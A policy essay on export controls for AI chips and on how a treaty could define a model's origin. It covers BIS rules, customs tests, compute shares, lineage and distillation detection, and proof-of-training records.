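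General Prohibition Ten bars anyone from buying, selling, using, financing, storing or servicing an item subject to the regulations if they know that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. The rule therefore covers a developer that trains a model on Nvidia chips it knows were smuggled, because it is using them, and a company that knowingly repairs the cluster, because it is servicing them.

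It is much more doubtful that the prohibition could apply to the finished model. It covers an item that is subject to the regulations when a violation has occurred in connection with that item. The smuggled chips meet both conditions, but training a model on them in Malaysia does not by itself make the model subject to the regulations. Another rule has to do that first. Section 734.9(l) did so on paper for very large closed models, but even then the violation would have concerned the chips, unless someone had also exported the weights without a licence.

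A customer who knowingly buys answers from a model running on smuggled chips is arguably helping to use or finance those chips. That argument depends on the hardware running the model now, so it would no longer apply if the developer moved the weights to lawfully bought servers, even though the model's training history would be the same. The US government could use General Prohibition Ten to punish people for a training run, but on an ordinary reading the rule gives it no power over the resulting model.

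In another policy statement that day, BIS said that a supplier might need a licence for chips if it knew that a data centre would use them to train a model for a company based in China or another restricted country, and that the model was meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The model's future use would trigger the requirement, but the licence would still be for the chips or the help given with them.

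### The control that replaced it

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (RIN 0694-AK50), formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 and noted that the Diffusion Rule had "never been enforced". Holland & Knight confirm that entry 4E091 and section 734.9(l) are both gone.

BIS kept the worldwide scope of section 734.9(h), as Morrison Foerster points out, so American law still applies to advanced chips made with American technology wherever they are sold. A later administration that wanted to control foreign models again would need to restore only the rule that extended controls from those chips to the model weights they produced.

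BIS replaced the old rule's worldwide licences with section 744.24, which controls supplies to certain data centres. Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 750 H100s, to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Officials decide applications case by case.

BIS tried to close obvious loopholes in the limit. It adds together the capacity of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot get around the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work among several buildings. The control also covers access through intermediaries and chips that are already installed. If a data centre in Thailand begins serving restricted customers next year, its owner or operator will need permission then. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced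 Computing* (2026) adds that BIS expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership, and to treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign. Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt.

This control targets training more directly than the old one. BIS says it wants to undermine the ability of companies in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. The text applies to computing power supplied "to or for" those companies, directly or indirectly. The word "for" could arguably cover a customer from an unrestricted country that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf. But the model would matter only as evidence of how someone used the chips. Once training ends, the November rule does not restrict the weights, copies of them or access to the model.

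The hypothetical Brazilian company's position has almost reversed. Brazil is one of the five countries for which BIS introduced a new licence requirement, so the company now needs permission to get 40,000 H100s. It also needs permission to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. It can send the finished weights to the Argentine bank or the company next door without US permission.

The legal basis for the new control is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought Congress would have to change the law before BIS could regulate remote access. BIS now calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls". Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the purpose as stopping companies from using data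 centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions on chips.

None of these rules has barred a foreign model from the American market. Even section 734.9(l) would have let the Brazilian company send its weights to a customer in the United States, because the regulations define a "reexport" as a shipment from one foreign country to another. The rule controlled who outside the United States could receive the weights. A treaty rule against models from non-parties would instead have to keep those models out of the parties' own markets, which is a matter for import law.

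In the November rule, BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, but it does not single out AI models or say which goods the United States might restrict. It lists the restrictions alongside new licence requirements for chips, a lower status for the country in the export control system, and penalties for the people and companies involved. Any such restriction would penalise a country for failing to police its data centres, and it could apply to software or to goods unrelated to AI, such as Brazilian coffee.

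## Deciding which models count: thresholds, shares and rules of origin

Section 734.9(l) set no minimum share of training on controlled chips and left licensing officers to decide which transfers to allow. A treaty that bars models outright needs firmer criteria, like those customs officials have long used for physical goods.

### How large a model has to be

The European Union's AI Act already sorts models by training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as "general-purpose" if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model is as capable as the most advanced ones, and its provider must do more to assess and reduce risks. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which puts it between the two thresholds. A treaty that copied the upper threshold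 would not cover it, and the American threshold of 10²⁶ did not cover it either.

The EU's procedure may be more useful to a treaty than its thresholds. Developers plan their computing well before a large run, so the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the Act, expects them to estimate the total before they start. If the estimate is over 10²⁵, they have two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how they reached it. The model is presumed to be highly capable, and the provider can contest this but has to supply the evidence. This rebuttable presumption already applies to AI models, although it concerns their capabilities and doesn't depend on which chips trained them.

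Any fixed threshold will also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. A treaty meant to keep out capable models from non-parties might therefore have to lower its threshold over time, whereas BIS had planned to raise its own.

### What customs law asks about a product

Customs officers need to know where a good comes from because tariffs and import bans often depend on the country. The simplest case is a good wholly obtained in one place, such as coffee grown in Brazil. Hardly any large models would qualify, because their training text comes from all over the world and they may start from another company's weights.

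A value-added test asks how much of a good's price a country contributed:

value-added share = (price − cost of foreign materials) ÷ price

The North American trade agreement generally requires 75% of a car's value to come from the region. A rule like this can't be applied to an open-weight model, because the model's price is zero. It also works badly for closed models, because a developer with offices in several countries can move value between them by changing what one subsidiary charges another for code or computing.

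Many trade agreements instead use customs codes to determine origin. A good takes a new origin if processing moves it from one four-digit heading to another, as when a mill turns wheat (heading 1001) into flour (1101). Retraining could not move an AI model to another heading. The codes classify physical goods, so a downloaded file has no heading, and a USB stick falls under heading 8523 whether it is blank or holds a model.

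The remaining test, substantial transformation, requires neither a price nor a tariff code. Under American law, processing passes this test if it produces a "new and different article of commerce" whose name, character or use is distinct from that of its materials. Training a model from scratch would surely pass, since it turns text and random numbers into something that can write a computer program. It is much harder to say what counts as a transformation once a working model exists.

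All four tests look at a product's materials and the work done on them, which is a drawback for a made-with rule. Trade agreements generally require officers to disregard the machines, energy and solvents used in production. The solvent that washed a circuit board would not affect the board's origin, and by the same reasoning, the chips that trained a model would not affect the model's origin.

### How US Customs has ruled on software

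US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) applies the substantial transformation test to software when a company wants to sell it to the federal government. For most larger purchases, agencies may buy only products of the United States or of listed countries, which do not include China or India. Software companies often write code in one country and do the "build" in another. The build compiles human-readable source code into object code that a computer can run.

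CBP first ruled on downloaded software in 2012, according to The Government Contractor's *Country Of Origin Requirements For Intangible Software* (2014). The French company Talend designed a database program in France, had the code written and tested in China, and then did the build in France. CBP found that the program was a product of France because the main design work and the build took place there. The build was only about 20% of the work, and the article points out that CBP did not explain why it mattered so much.

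Later rulings have favoured the build more strongly. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Notice of Issuance of Final Determination Concerning FLY Server* (2025) breaks down the hours spent on a tool for moving files into Microsoft's office software. Programmers in China did four-fifths of the coding and two-thirds of the testing. The build, done entirely in the United States, took 15% of the total hours, and CBP ruled that the last substantial transformation occurred there. Most of the other work was also done in the United States, so this was not a hard case. The same notice cites a stronger example from 2016, in which a company wrote all its source code in Malaysia, then compiled it and put it on discs in the United States. CBP still treated the result as transformed in the United States.

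The build can also be largely automatic. *CBP US Is Country of Origin for Unifyia Platform Software* (International Trade Today, 2025) quotes CBP's finding that code written in India became a finished program when it moved through either of two US-based platforms.

For a model trained from scratch, the training run is the closest equivalent of the software build, so the model would originate where the data centre is. But converting finished weights to a smaller number format looks more like compiling, since it is mechanical and makes the file easier to run. If conversion counted as the build, a developer could change its model's country of origin in an afternoon by renting a server abroad.

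A different ruling suggests that fine-tuning would not count as substantial transformation. Crowell & Moring's *Preload of Generic Software Precludes Finding of Substantial Transformation in U.S.* (2016) describes how CBP treated network transceivers, devices that send and receive data. CBP found that loading software onto blank transceivers in the United States transformed them, but replacing generic software on working ones with a better proprietary version did not, even though it added functions. A fine-tuned model resembles the working transceivers because it could already perform some tasks before the new owner improved it.

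### The direct share

A made-with rule needs to measure the use of an input, and substantial transformation does not do that. The natural measure for a model is its direct share:

direct share = FLOP done on controlled chips ÷ all FLOP in the model's own training

"Own training" excludes the computing used to train any earlier model that the developer started from. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about as many as DeepSeek-V3. The developer runs the main stage, 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, on uncontrolled chips and all the later training, 0.8 × 10²⁴, on smuggled Nvidia chips. The smuggled chips' direct share is 0.8 ÷ 3.3, or 24%.

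Other ways of counting give very different answers. Assume the Nvidia chips perform 340 trillion operations per second and rent for $2 an hour, while the uncontrolled ones are half as fast and rent for 50 cents.

| What is counted | On controlled chips | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 0.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 24% |
| Chip-hours | 0.65 million | 4.74 million | 14% |
| Chip rental | $1.31 million | $3.35 million | 39% |
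| Chip rental plus $5 million for staff and data | $1.31 million | $8.35 million | 16% |
| Operations in the main stage only | 0 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 0% |
| Operations in later training only | 0.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.8 × 10²⁴ | 100% |

Chip-hours understate the contribution of fast chips, which are the ones a treaty is most likely to control. Rental cost depends on prices that a developer can influence, especially if it rents from a sister company. Counting by stage makes sense only if the drafters know which stage matters most, which may change with training methods. Operations are the best basis, because neither the price nor the speed of the chips affects the count, but the treaty would still have to say which operations to include.

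In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the developer adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. One set of computers can generate the attempts while another adjusts the weights. Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, trained a coding model this way. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes generating the attempts in clusters in the United States and Europe. After each training step, these clusters downloaded a few gigabytes of changes to the weights, and they needed no direct connection to the training cluster. If a treaty counted only the chips that adjust the weights, a developer could generate every attempt on smuggled chips and truthfully report a direct share of zero.

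The share also depends on whether operations are weighted by their numerical precision. Cursor ran part of its reinforcement learning with 4-bit numbers and part with 8-bit numbers. A plain count treats these operations alike, but the American measure of chip performance weights each operation by its number of bits. If the smuggled chips in the example had used 16-bit numbers and the other chips 8-bit ones, this weighting would raise the direct share from 24% to 39%.

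American export law offers two possible limits. Under its de minimis ("too small to matter") rules, a foreign-made good generally comes under American law if controlled American content exceeds 25% of its value, or 10% if it is going to a country under the strictest sanctions, such as Iran. Suppose a Brazilian machine sells for $10,000 and contains $2,000 of American parts that would need a licence for the destination. The American share is 20%, so this rule covers the machine if it goes to Iran but not if it goes to Argentina. For some sensitive items, any amount of controlled American content is enough.

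These rules depend on what a product contains, so they would not cover a model. But applying their 25% limit to the example model shows how much the choice of measure matters. The model is just under the limit if the treaty counts operations and well over it if the treaty counts rent. The AI Diffusion Rule was stricter in one provision. According to the text in AGORA, data centres with special approval to receive chips needed permission to train a covered model, even "in part", outside a short list of countries.

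A percentage threshold also has two weaknesses. First, a developer can lower a model's percentage by training it more on uncontrolled chips. Bringing the example model down to 10% would take another 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost about $3.8 million at the assumed prices. That is more than all the chip time in the original run cost, but the extra training can improve the model. Second, a percentage threshold allows larger runs to use more controlled computation. A tenth of the 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations behind the hypothetical Brazilian model is more than four times the total used to train DeepSeek-V3. A treaty could fix both weaknesses by covering any model that exceeds either a set share or a set number of operations on controlled chips.

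### When a modified model becomes a new one

The EU guidelines contain the nearest thing to a transformation test for AI models. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For DeepSeek-V3, the threshold would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

The original model's training compute may be secret. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that a company that cannot find or estimate it should use a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk (roughly, the most advanced ones) and a third of 10²³ for the rest. If DeepSeek had kept V3's compute secret, a company modifying V3 might have had to use the lower figure, which is about 33 times smaller than a third of V3's actual compute. Companies that modify models therefore have a good reason to find out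 how much compute the originals used.

But when the original provider retrains its own model, or pays someone else to do so, the Commission regards the result as the same model, no matter how extensive the retraining. A treaty would need a similar rule. Otherwise, a developer could free a model from restrictions by hiring a contractor to retrain it.

A third of the original compute is a quarter of the combined total, since ⅓ ÷ (1 + ⅓) = ¼. Under a similar limit in the AI Diffusion Rule, approved data centres could fine-tune a covered model with up to 25% of its original training operations, or a fifth of the combined total.

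The one-third test would be generous to developers if a treaty used it to decide when a model loses its origin, because three-quarters of the computing behind a "new" model could have come from a prohibited run. The Commission designed the test to spare most companies that fine-tune models from the paperwork, and even a company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes. That company also becomes a provider under the guidelines, which still recognise the original provider's contribution. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Commission expects to judge each case on its facts.

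### Composer 2 as a test

Cursor launched Composer 2 under its own name in March 2026. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users spotted references to Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and pressed Cursor to explain. Cursor's technical report names Kimi K2.5 as the base model, with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot confirmed that its model was "the foundation" of Composer 2 and said that Cursor used it through an American hosting company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership.

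Cursor first trained Kimi further on a large amount of code, using Nvidia B300 chips, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. A Cursor executive told users that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base model. If so, Cursor's training used about three times as much computing as Moonshot's. That is about nine times the EU threshold, so Composer 2 would clearly count as a new model under that test.

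Under American customs law, Composer 2 might or might not count as a new product. The name changed so completely that customers had to work out the connection to Kimi themselves. The use narrowed from a general model to one specialised in programming. Whether the character changed depends on the benchmark. On CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions, Kimi scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing bugs in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7, while Kimi scored 65.1 in Cursor's test and 73.0 in Moonshot's own. CBP might treat Cursor's training as a build that produced a new product, or it might treat Kimi like the working transceivers that got better software.

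The successor shows the weakness of percentages. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85% of that model's computing to Cursor's own additional training, which started from the same Kimi weights. Moonshot's share has therefore fallen from about a quarter to 15%, although Moonshot's training run is the same. These figures come from Cursor, which had an obvious interest in making the base look small.

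The direct share counts only the chips used in Cursor's own training, not those Moonshot used to train Kimi. American law does not restrict an American company's use of B300s in the United States. If a treaty treated those chips as authorised, Composer 2's direct share would be zero even if Moonshot had trained Kimi entirely on smuggled ones. To prevent that, the treaty would also have to count the chips used to train the earlier models that a model was built on.

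### Developer, place and input

People usually give a model the nationality of the company that released it. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Models don't have passports* that this is a poor guide to how the model was made. They work at the network company Cisco and at VAIL, which compares AI models by their behaviour. They studied Nvidia's Nemotron models because Nvidia discloses that some began as Qwen models from China's Alibaba, some as Llama models from America's Meta, and some as Nvidia's own.

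Each company used its own tool to test whether these relationships were still detectable. Cisco's tool compares statistics of the models' weights, while VAIL's runs every model on the same text and compares the outputs. For each Nemotron model, the researchers counted how many of the most similar models in a catalogue were Qwen models. Cisco used the 15 most similar from a catalogue of 184 models, and VAIL used the 100 most similar from a catalogue of 1,159.

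| Starting weights of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nvidia's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

The averages follow the documented ancestry in both catalogues, so relabelling and further training had not removed the connection. Individual models are much harder to place. In VAIL's results, the Qwen share ranged from 0% to 54% among models that started from Qwen and from 1% to 38% among those that started from Nvidia's own weights. A customs officer with a reading of 20% for one model could not tell which group the model belonged to. Chang and colleagues treat similarity as a reason to investigate, not as proof, because two models may also resemble each other after learning from the same data.

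A publisher's location reveals little about a model's origins. For example, Nvidia trained AceReason-Nemotron-7B, one of the models in Cisco's catalogue, from a DeepSeek model that DeepSeek had made from Alibaba's Qwen. A ban on models from Chinese companies would still allow it, because Nvidia is American.

Rules that define a model's origin by its developer, its place of training or the chips used to train it can give different results. Suppose that China stays outside a treaty and Malaysia joins. A Chinese company smuggles Nvidia chips into a Malaysian data centre and trains a model there. A rule based on place would admit the model because Malaysia is a party to the treaty. A rule based on the developer would keep it out, but would also keep out the company's next model even if that one was trained on uncontrolled Chinese chips. The developer rule would also admit a model that an American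 start-up had trained on smuggled chips. Only a rule based on the chips would treat all three models correctly, excluding the two trained on smuggled chips and admitting the one trained on uncontrolled chips.

A model may not be trained in a single place. Cursor's reinforcement learning used GPUs in three regions and ordinary processors in four. A made-with rule doesn't have to settle the model's nationality, because it concerns only the chips.

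The developer and the place of training still matter for enforcement. In the Malaysian example, the treaty could require Malaysia to let inspectors into the data centre, but it could not require China to do so if the company had trained the same model there.

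## Whether fine-tuning and distillation remove a model's origin

A developer can build on an earlier model by starting from its weights or by training a new model on its outputs. In both cases the direct share leaves out the earlier model's training, as it did with Composer 2 and Kimi.

### What the new model inherits

Fine-tuning adjusts the parent model's weights, and quantising stores them with fewer digits. Merging combines the weights of two or more models of the same design, in the simplest case by averaging them. In each case, the new file contains an altered version of the original weights.

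In distillation, a developer collects answers from one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to produce similar ones. The developer does not copy the teacher's weights into the student, which can have a different size and design.

The student still needs starting weights, which may come from a third model. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from its own R1. The resulting model combines somewhat altered Alibaba weights with R1's way of reasoning. A rule that traced only weights would link this model to the chips Alibaba used but not to the ones that trained R1.

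### Counting the ancestors' computing

The lineage share extends the direct share to earlier models:

lineage share = FLOP done on controlled chips, for the model and all its ancestors ÷ all FLOP for the model and all its ancestors

Each ancestor counts once, even if the model descends from it by two routes, as when a developer merges two fine-tuned versions of the same base model.

Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations on controlled chips, about as many as DeepSeek-V3 took, and then uses 0.3 × 10²⁴ operations on uncontrolled chips to distil it into a student. The student's direct share is 0 ÷ 0.3, or 0%, and its lineage share is 3.3 ÷ (3.3 + 0.3), or 92%.

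Counting the parent's computing in full seems fair for fine-tuned, quantised and merged models, because their makers received the whole product of the original run. It is more debatable for a distilled student, whose maker received only a sample of what the teacher can do. One alternative is to count just the computing that produced the sample. Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight, so 10 billion tokens from a teacher with 37 billion active weights would take

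2 × (37 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

or about one part in 4,500 of the teacher's training. Another alternative is to divide the teacher's training among all its students. If there are a thousand of them, the four methods give these results for each:

| How the teacher's computing counts | Controlled FLOP | Total FLOP | Student's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (direct share) | 0 | 0.3 × 10²⁴ | 0% |
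| Only for generating the outputs, on controlled chips | 0.0007 × 10²⁴ | 0.3007 × 10²⁴ | 0.2% |
| Training divided among 1,000 students | 0.0033 × 10²⁴ | 0.3033 × 10²⁴ | 1.1% |
| Training counted in full (lineage share) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 92% |

If the teacher's computing is divided among its students, each student's status depends on how many others there are. The teacher's computing makes up 92% of the total for an only student but 25% once there are 33 students, although the first student has not changed. The teacher's developer could even make extra students to lower this share.

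Counting the teacher's training compute in full for each student avoids this problem. With a thousand students, the same computing is counted a thousand times. That would be wrong in an energy account, but it does no harm in a test of origin, because many students can share the same teacher.

Full counting would also let a developer lower a model's lineage share by training it on outputs from a large lawful model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations on smuggled chips, and also trains it on outputs from an American model that took 10²⁶ operations on authorised chips. The American model's operations count towards the total, so the lineage share is 3.3 ÷ 103.3, or 3%. A treaty would therefore have to test the direct share as well, and restrict any model that exceeded the limit on either measure.

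The hardest case is chatbot output that a developer collects without intending to. People paste chatbot answers into forum posts, product reviews and computer code, and developers later gather these pages from the web as training text. If a few such pages made the chatbot an ancestor of the new model, with all its computing counted, new models would soon descend from every popular chatbot, and even treaty members' models would have ancestors from outside the treaty. The drafters would need to set a minimum amount of text, or a test of whether the developer meant to collect it.

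### Tests that need the weights

An investigator who has two models' weights can check whether one descends from the other, or both from a common ancestor. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a way to do this without running either model. A typical language model is a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the numbers passing through it. Multiplying the tables of weights inside a block gives a square table that roughly summarises the correction. Trained models tend to have a similar pattern along the diagonal of this table, whatever their origin, so the method subtracts that pattern and compares what is left, block by block. The average similarity is close to 1 for related models and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

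They tried the method on small models of about 30 million parameters, which they had trained on simple stories:

| Relation to the original model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Quantised | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.980 |
| Pruned (30% to 70% of weights removed) | 0.937 |
| Distilled into a student with fresh weights | 0.002 |
| Trained independently | 0.003 |

The distilled students scored no higher than unrelated models, even though distillation had made their predictions more like their teachers'. There were only three students, but the result is as expected if distillation passes no weights from teacher to student.

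Thakur and Khoury also compared Meta's Llama 2 with public models. Two versions fine-tuned for conversation scored above 0.99, and seven independent models of matching design scored below 0.001. Code Llama, which Meta had trained much further on computer code, scored 0.336. The method works only if the two models have the same number of layers and the same layer width, and it cannot show which model was derived from the other.

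*SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests for traces of a model's random starting weights. These weights make an untrained model favour some tokens over others by chance, and a faint version of these preferences survives training. The test gives two models the same random inputs, finds the outputs that both tend to score lowest, and checks whether those scores rise and fall together. The correlation between a trained model and its untrained version can be as small as 0.006, but with enough inputs it can be distinguished from chance.

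Four small models were trained on the same text in the same order, with different random starting weights, to check that the test was not just detecting similar training data. Each finished model matched its own starting weights and no other model's. Code Llama still matched Llama 2 after 500 billion tokens of further training, with a p-value of 0.002, meaning that unrelated models would produce a match at least that strong about once in 500 tries.

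In a benchmark of 58 public models, the method ranked derived models above unrelated ones about 99% of the time. Tong and colleagues also report a perfect score for the benchmark's distilled models. This probably doesn't contradict Thakur and Khoury, because the benchmark counts a model as derived only if its developers used the source's weights. The distilled models presumably started from those weights, as DeepSeek's distilled models started from Qwen's. For DeepSeek's models, the test would lead an investigator to Alibaba, which developed Qwen, but would not identify the teacher model they were distilled from.

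These results suggest that treaty inspectors could trace altered copies of an open-weight model fairly well. For a closed model, the developer would have to hand over the weights. In either case, a match identifies only the parent model, so inspectors would still have to establish which chips trained it.

### Tests that need only outputs

A student model trained from fresh weights resembles its teacher only in its behaviour, so tests for distillation compare the text the two models produce. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) could tell models apart by their writing even when the models were trained on exactly the same data.

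*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents the best recent method that needs only text. The method replaces each word with its part of speech and counts short sequences (such as determiner, adjective, noun) to build a grammatical profile of each suspected teacher. It then measures how close the student's answers are to each profile, adjusting for how close the suspects are to one another. If no suspect stands out, the method can leave the teacher unidentified.

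The researchers tested the method on twelve public models that various groups had made by further training DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models. It picked R1 as the teacher from ten candidates for all twelve, and did not pick R1 for the two Qwen models from before the distillation. In a separate experiment with student models whose teachers were known, it identified the teacher for 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When the researchers removed the real teacher from the candidates, the method did not identify any of the others as the teacher.

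Accuracy fell sharply when the list included models closely related to the teacher. Jang and colleagues warn against treating a match as conclusive. The method also requires text from the suspected teacher, so it cannot identify a teacher that a developer has kept private.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses more information, namely the probabilities the student assigns to each token and an earlier version of the student for comparison. If the student assigns a higher probability to a candidate teacher's text than the earlier version did, that is evidence that the candidate is the teacher. When the true teacher was one of four candidates, the method identified it for all 19 students. On the harder task of deciding whether any candidate was the teacher, it detected 13 of the 19. It detected only one of seven students of Meta's Llama 3.3,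 which does not write out its reasoning before it answers. With R1 as the teacher, accuracy fell to zero when the method used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning.

The signal appeared after a student model had trained on only 32 of a teacher model's answers. A test this sensitive is a poor guide to how much the student learned from its teacher, which a legal limit would have to measure.

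Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, also applied the method to OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS. It ranked DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ as the most likely teachers. But R1 showed signs of having learned from OpenAI's o1, so the resemblance may have originated with OpenAI. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and they lacked a suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS. An official who took the ranking literally would classify GPT-OSS, an American model, as derived from a Chinese one.

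A teacher's developer can make detection easier by watermarking, using a secret key to add a faint statistical pattern to everything the model writes. Students pick up the pattern. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a detector flagged about 80% of texts from students of watermarked teachers and between 1% and 2% of texts from students of unmarked ones. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,200 students using only their outputs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 79% of students under the easiest watermark setting and 45% under the hardest, compared with 29% and about 1% for an earlier method.

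According to Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, the American company Anthropic has watermarked text from its Claude models released since August 2026. It has a commercial interest in catching imitators. Under a made-with rule, however, the teacher model would belong to a developer outside the treaty that wants to sell the student model. That developer would have no reason to watermark the teacher's text, because the watermark could be used as evidence against it.

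A developer determined to hide a model's ancestry can defeat any of these marks, so a test that finds no mark does not show that the model has no restricted ancestor.

### Anthropic's allegations of February 2026

The most prominent attempt to trace distillation so far used none of these tests. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting Claude's outputs to improve their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 (less than 1% of the total) to DeepSeek.

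Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the developers used resellers, and that it identified them from internet addresses, account details and traffic patterns. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. A model trained this way learns from Claude's grades and may never be trained on text Claude wrote, so a test of style could miss the connection.

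The statement gives totals and examples but no logs that an outsider could check. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and supports export controls on chips. It acknowledges that distillation is a "widely used and legitimate training method" and objects to fraudulent access and breach of its terms. The evidence it describes mostly concerns who collected the outputs, and their use in training is largely an inference.

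A spokesman for China's embassy in Washington called a later American claim, about Moonshot's Kimi K3, "entirely unfounded", according to a July 2026 report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

The complaint in the February case was about the copying of Claude, an American model, and not about the chips that had trained it, so this is not a made-with case. But it shows how little text distillation may involve. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of DeepSeek-V3's training text. A treaty that ignored teachers supplying less than 1% of a student's training text would miss a campaign of this size. Anthropic could also search its own logs, but officials enforcing a made-with rule against an outsider would not have such logs.

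### Whether origin should lapse after distillation

Customs law offers a good reason to treat distillation as removing a model's origin. A student model has none of its teacher's weights and may differ in size and design, so it is about as new and different an article as training can produce. Its own training also used no controlled chips. Barring such models would put a heavy burden on honest developers, who would have to show that the trillions of tokens they had collected included no text from a barred model.

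Evading the restriction this way would be cheap. The student's 0.3 × 10²⁴ operations would cost about $245,000 on the uncontrolled chips priced in the earlier example (170 trillion operations per second at 50 cents an hour). An outsider could train a teacher on smuggled chips, distil it at home and sell the student throughout the treaty's markets.

The outsider's distilled model would lose some quality. A State Department cable from April 2026, quoted by The Standard, said that models made by unauthorised distillation match the originals on selected tests but not in full performance. That may not hurt sales much, because many customers want a smaller and cheaper model. Anthropic points out that leading developers routinely distil their own models to make such versions. If distillation removed a model's origin, the rule would bar the outsider's large model but admit the smaller one, which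 the outsider could sell most widely.

That objection is decisive where one company controls both models. It is much weaker where a developer with no connection to the teacher has picked up some of its text from the web, since that developer earns nothing from doing so. A treaty could therefore keep the origin only if the student's developer also made or commissioned the teacher, or deliberately collected its outputs in bulk. The European Commission draws a similar line when it treats a model retrained by its original provider as the same model. Tests on outputs could not decide such cases, because 32 answers can leave a trace and the text does not show how the developer got them. The tests could still give investigators grounds to demand the developer's training records.

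## Proving training history with records kept during training

Training records help an investigator only if the developer could not have invented them afterwards. A log showing that 2,000 permitted chips ran for two months is just a text file, which the developer could write or edit at any time. Researchers have proposed checking such a log by repeating parts of the training or by having the hardware sign a record of what it ran. Both methods need the developer's cooperation.

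### Repeating parts of a training run

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the "Proof-of-Training-Data", a procedure by which a developer can convince an outside verifier that particular data produced a particular set of weights. The developer hands over a transcript containing the data, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers of large models already save at intervals during training.

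The verifier picks a segment of the training run between two checkpoints, loads the earlier checkpoint, trains it on the data listed for that segment, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. Repeating the whole run would be the surest test, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

Spot checks like this catch large frauds much more easily than small ones. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier repeats k segments chosen at random, the chance of hitting at least one false segment is about

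1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

With 20 repeated segments, the chance is 88% if a tenth of the run is false but only 18% if a hundredth is.

Choi and colleagues therefore added a test that needs less computation and can cover every segment. A model does slightly better on text it has just been trained on than on similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. If a checkpoint lacks this advantage on the text the developer claims to have just used, the verifier has a reason to repeat the training for that segment. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests, applied to 1% of the data, would take 1.3% as much computation as the original training. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be about 36,000 chip-hours, or $72,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed.

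A dishonest developer could also work backwards from the finished weights. The crudest method is to declare that training started from those weights and took no steps. A more careful forger would choose convenient starting weights, or write training texts that push the weights towards the desired result.

To prevent forgery, the procedure doesn't let the developer choose the starting weights or the order of the training data. The developer runs the dataset through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code that changes completely if one bit of the file changes. That code, combined with a small random number, determines both the weights and the order. A forger who altered one text to steer the training would therefore reshuffle all the others.

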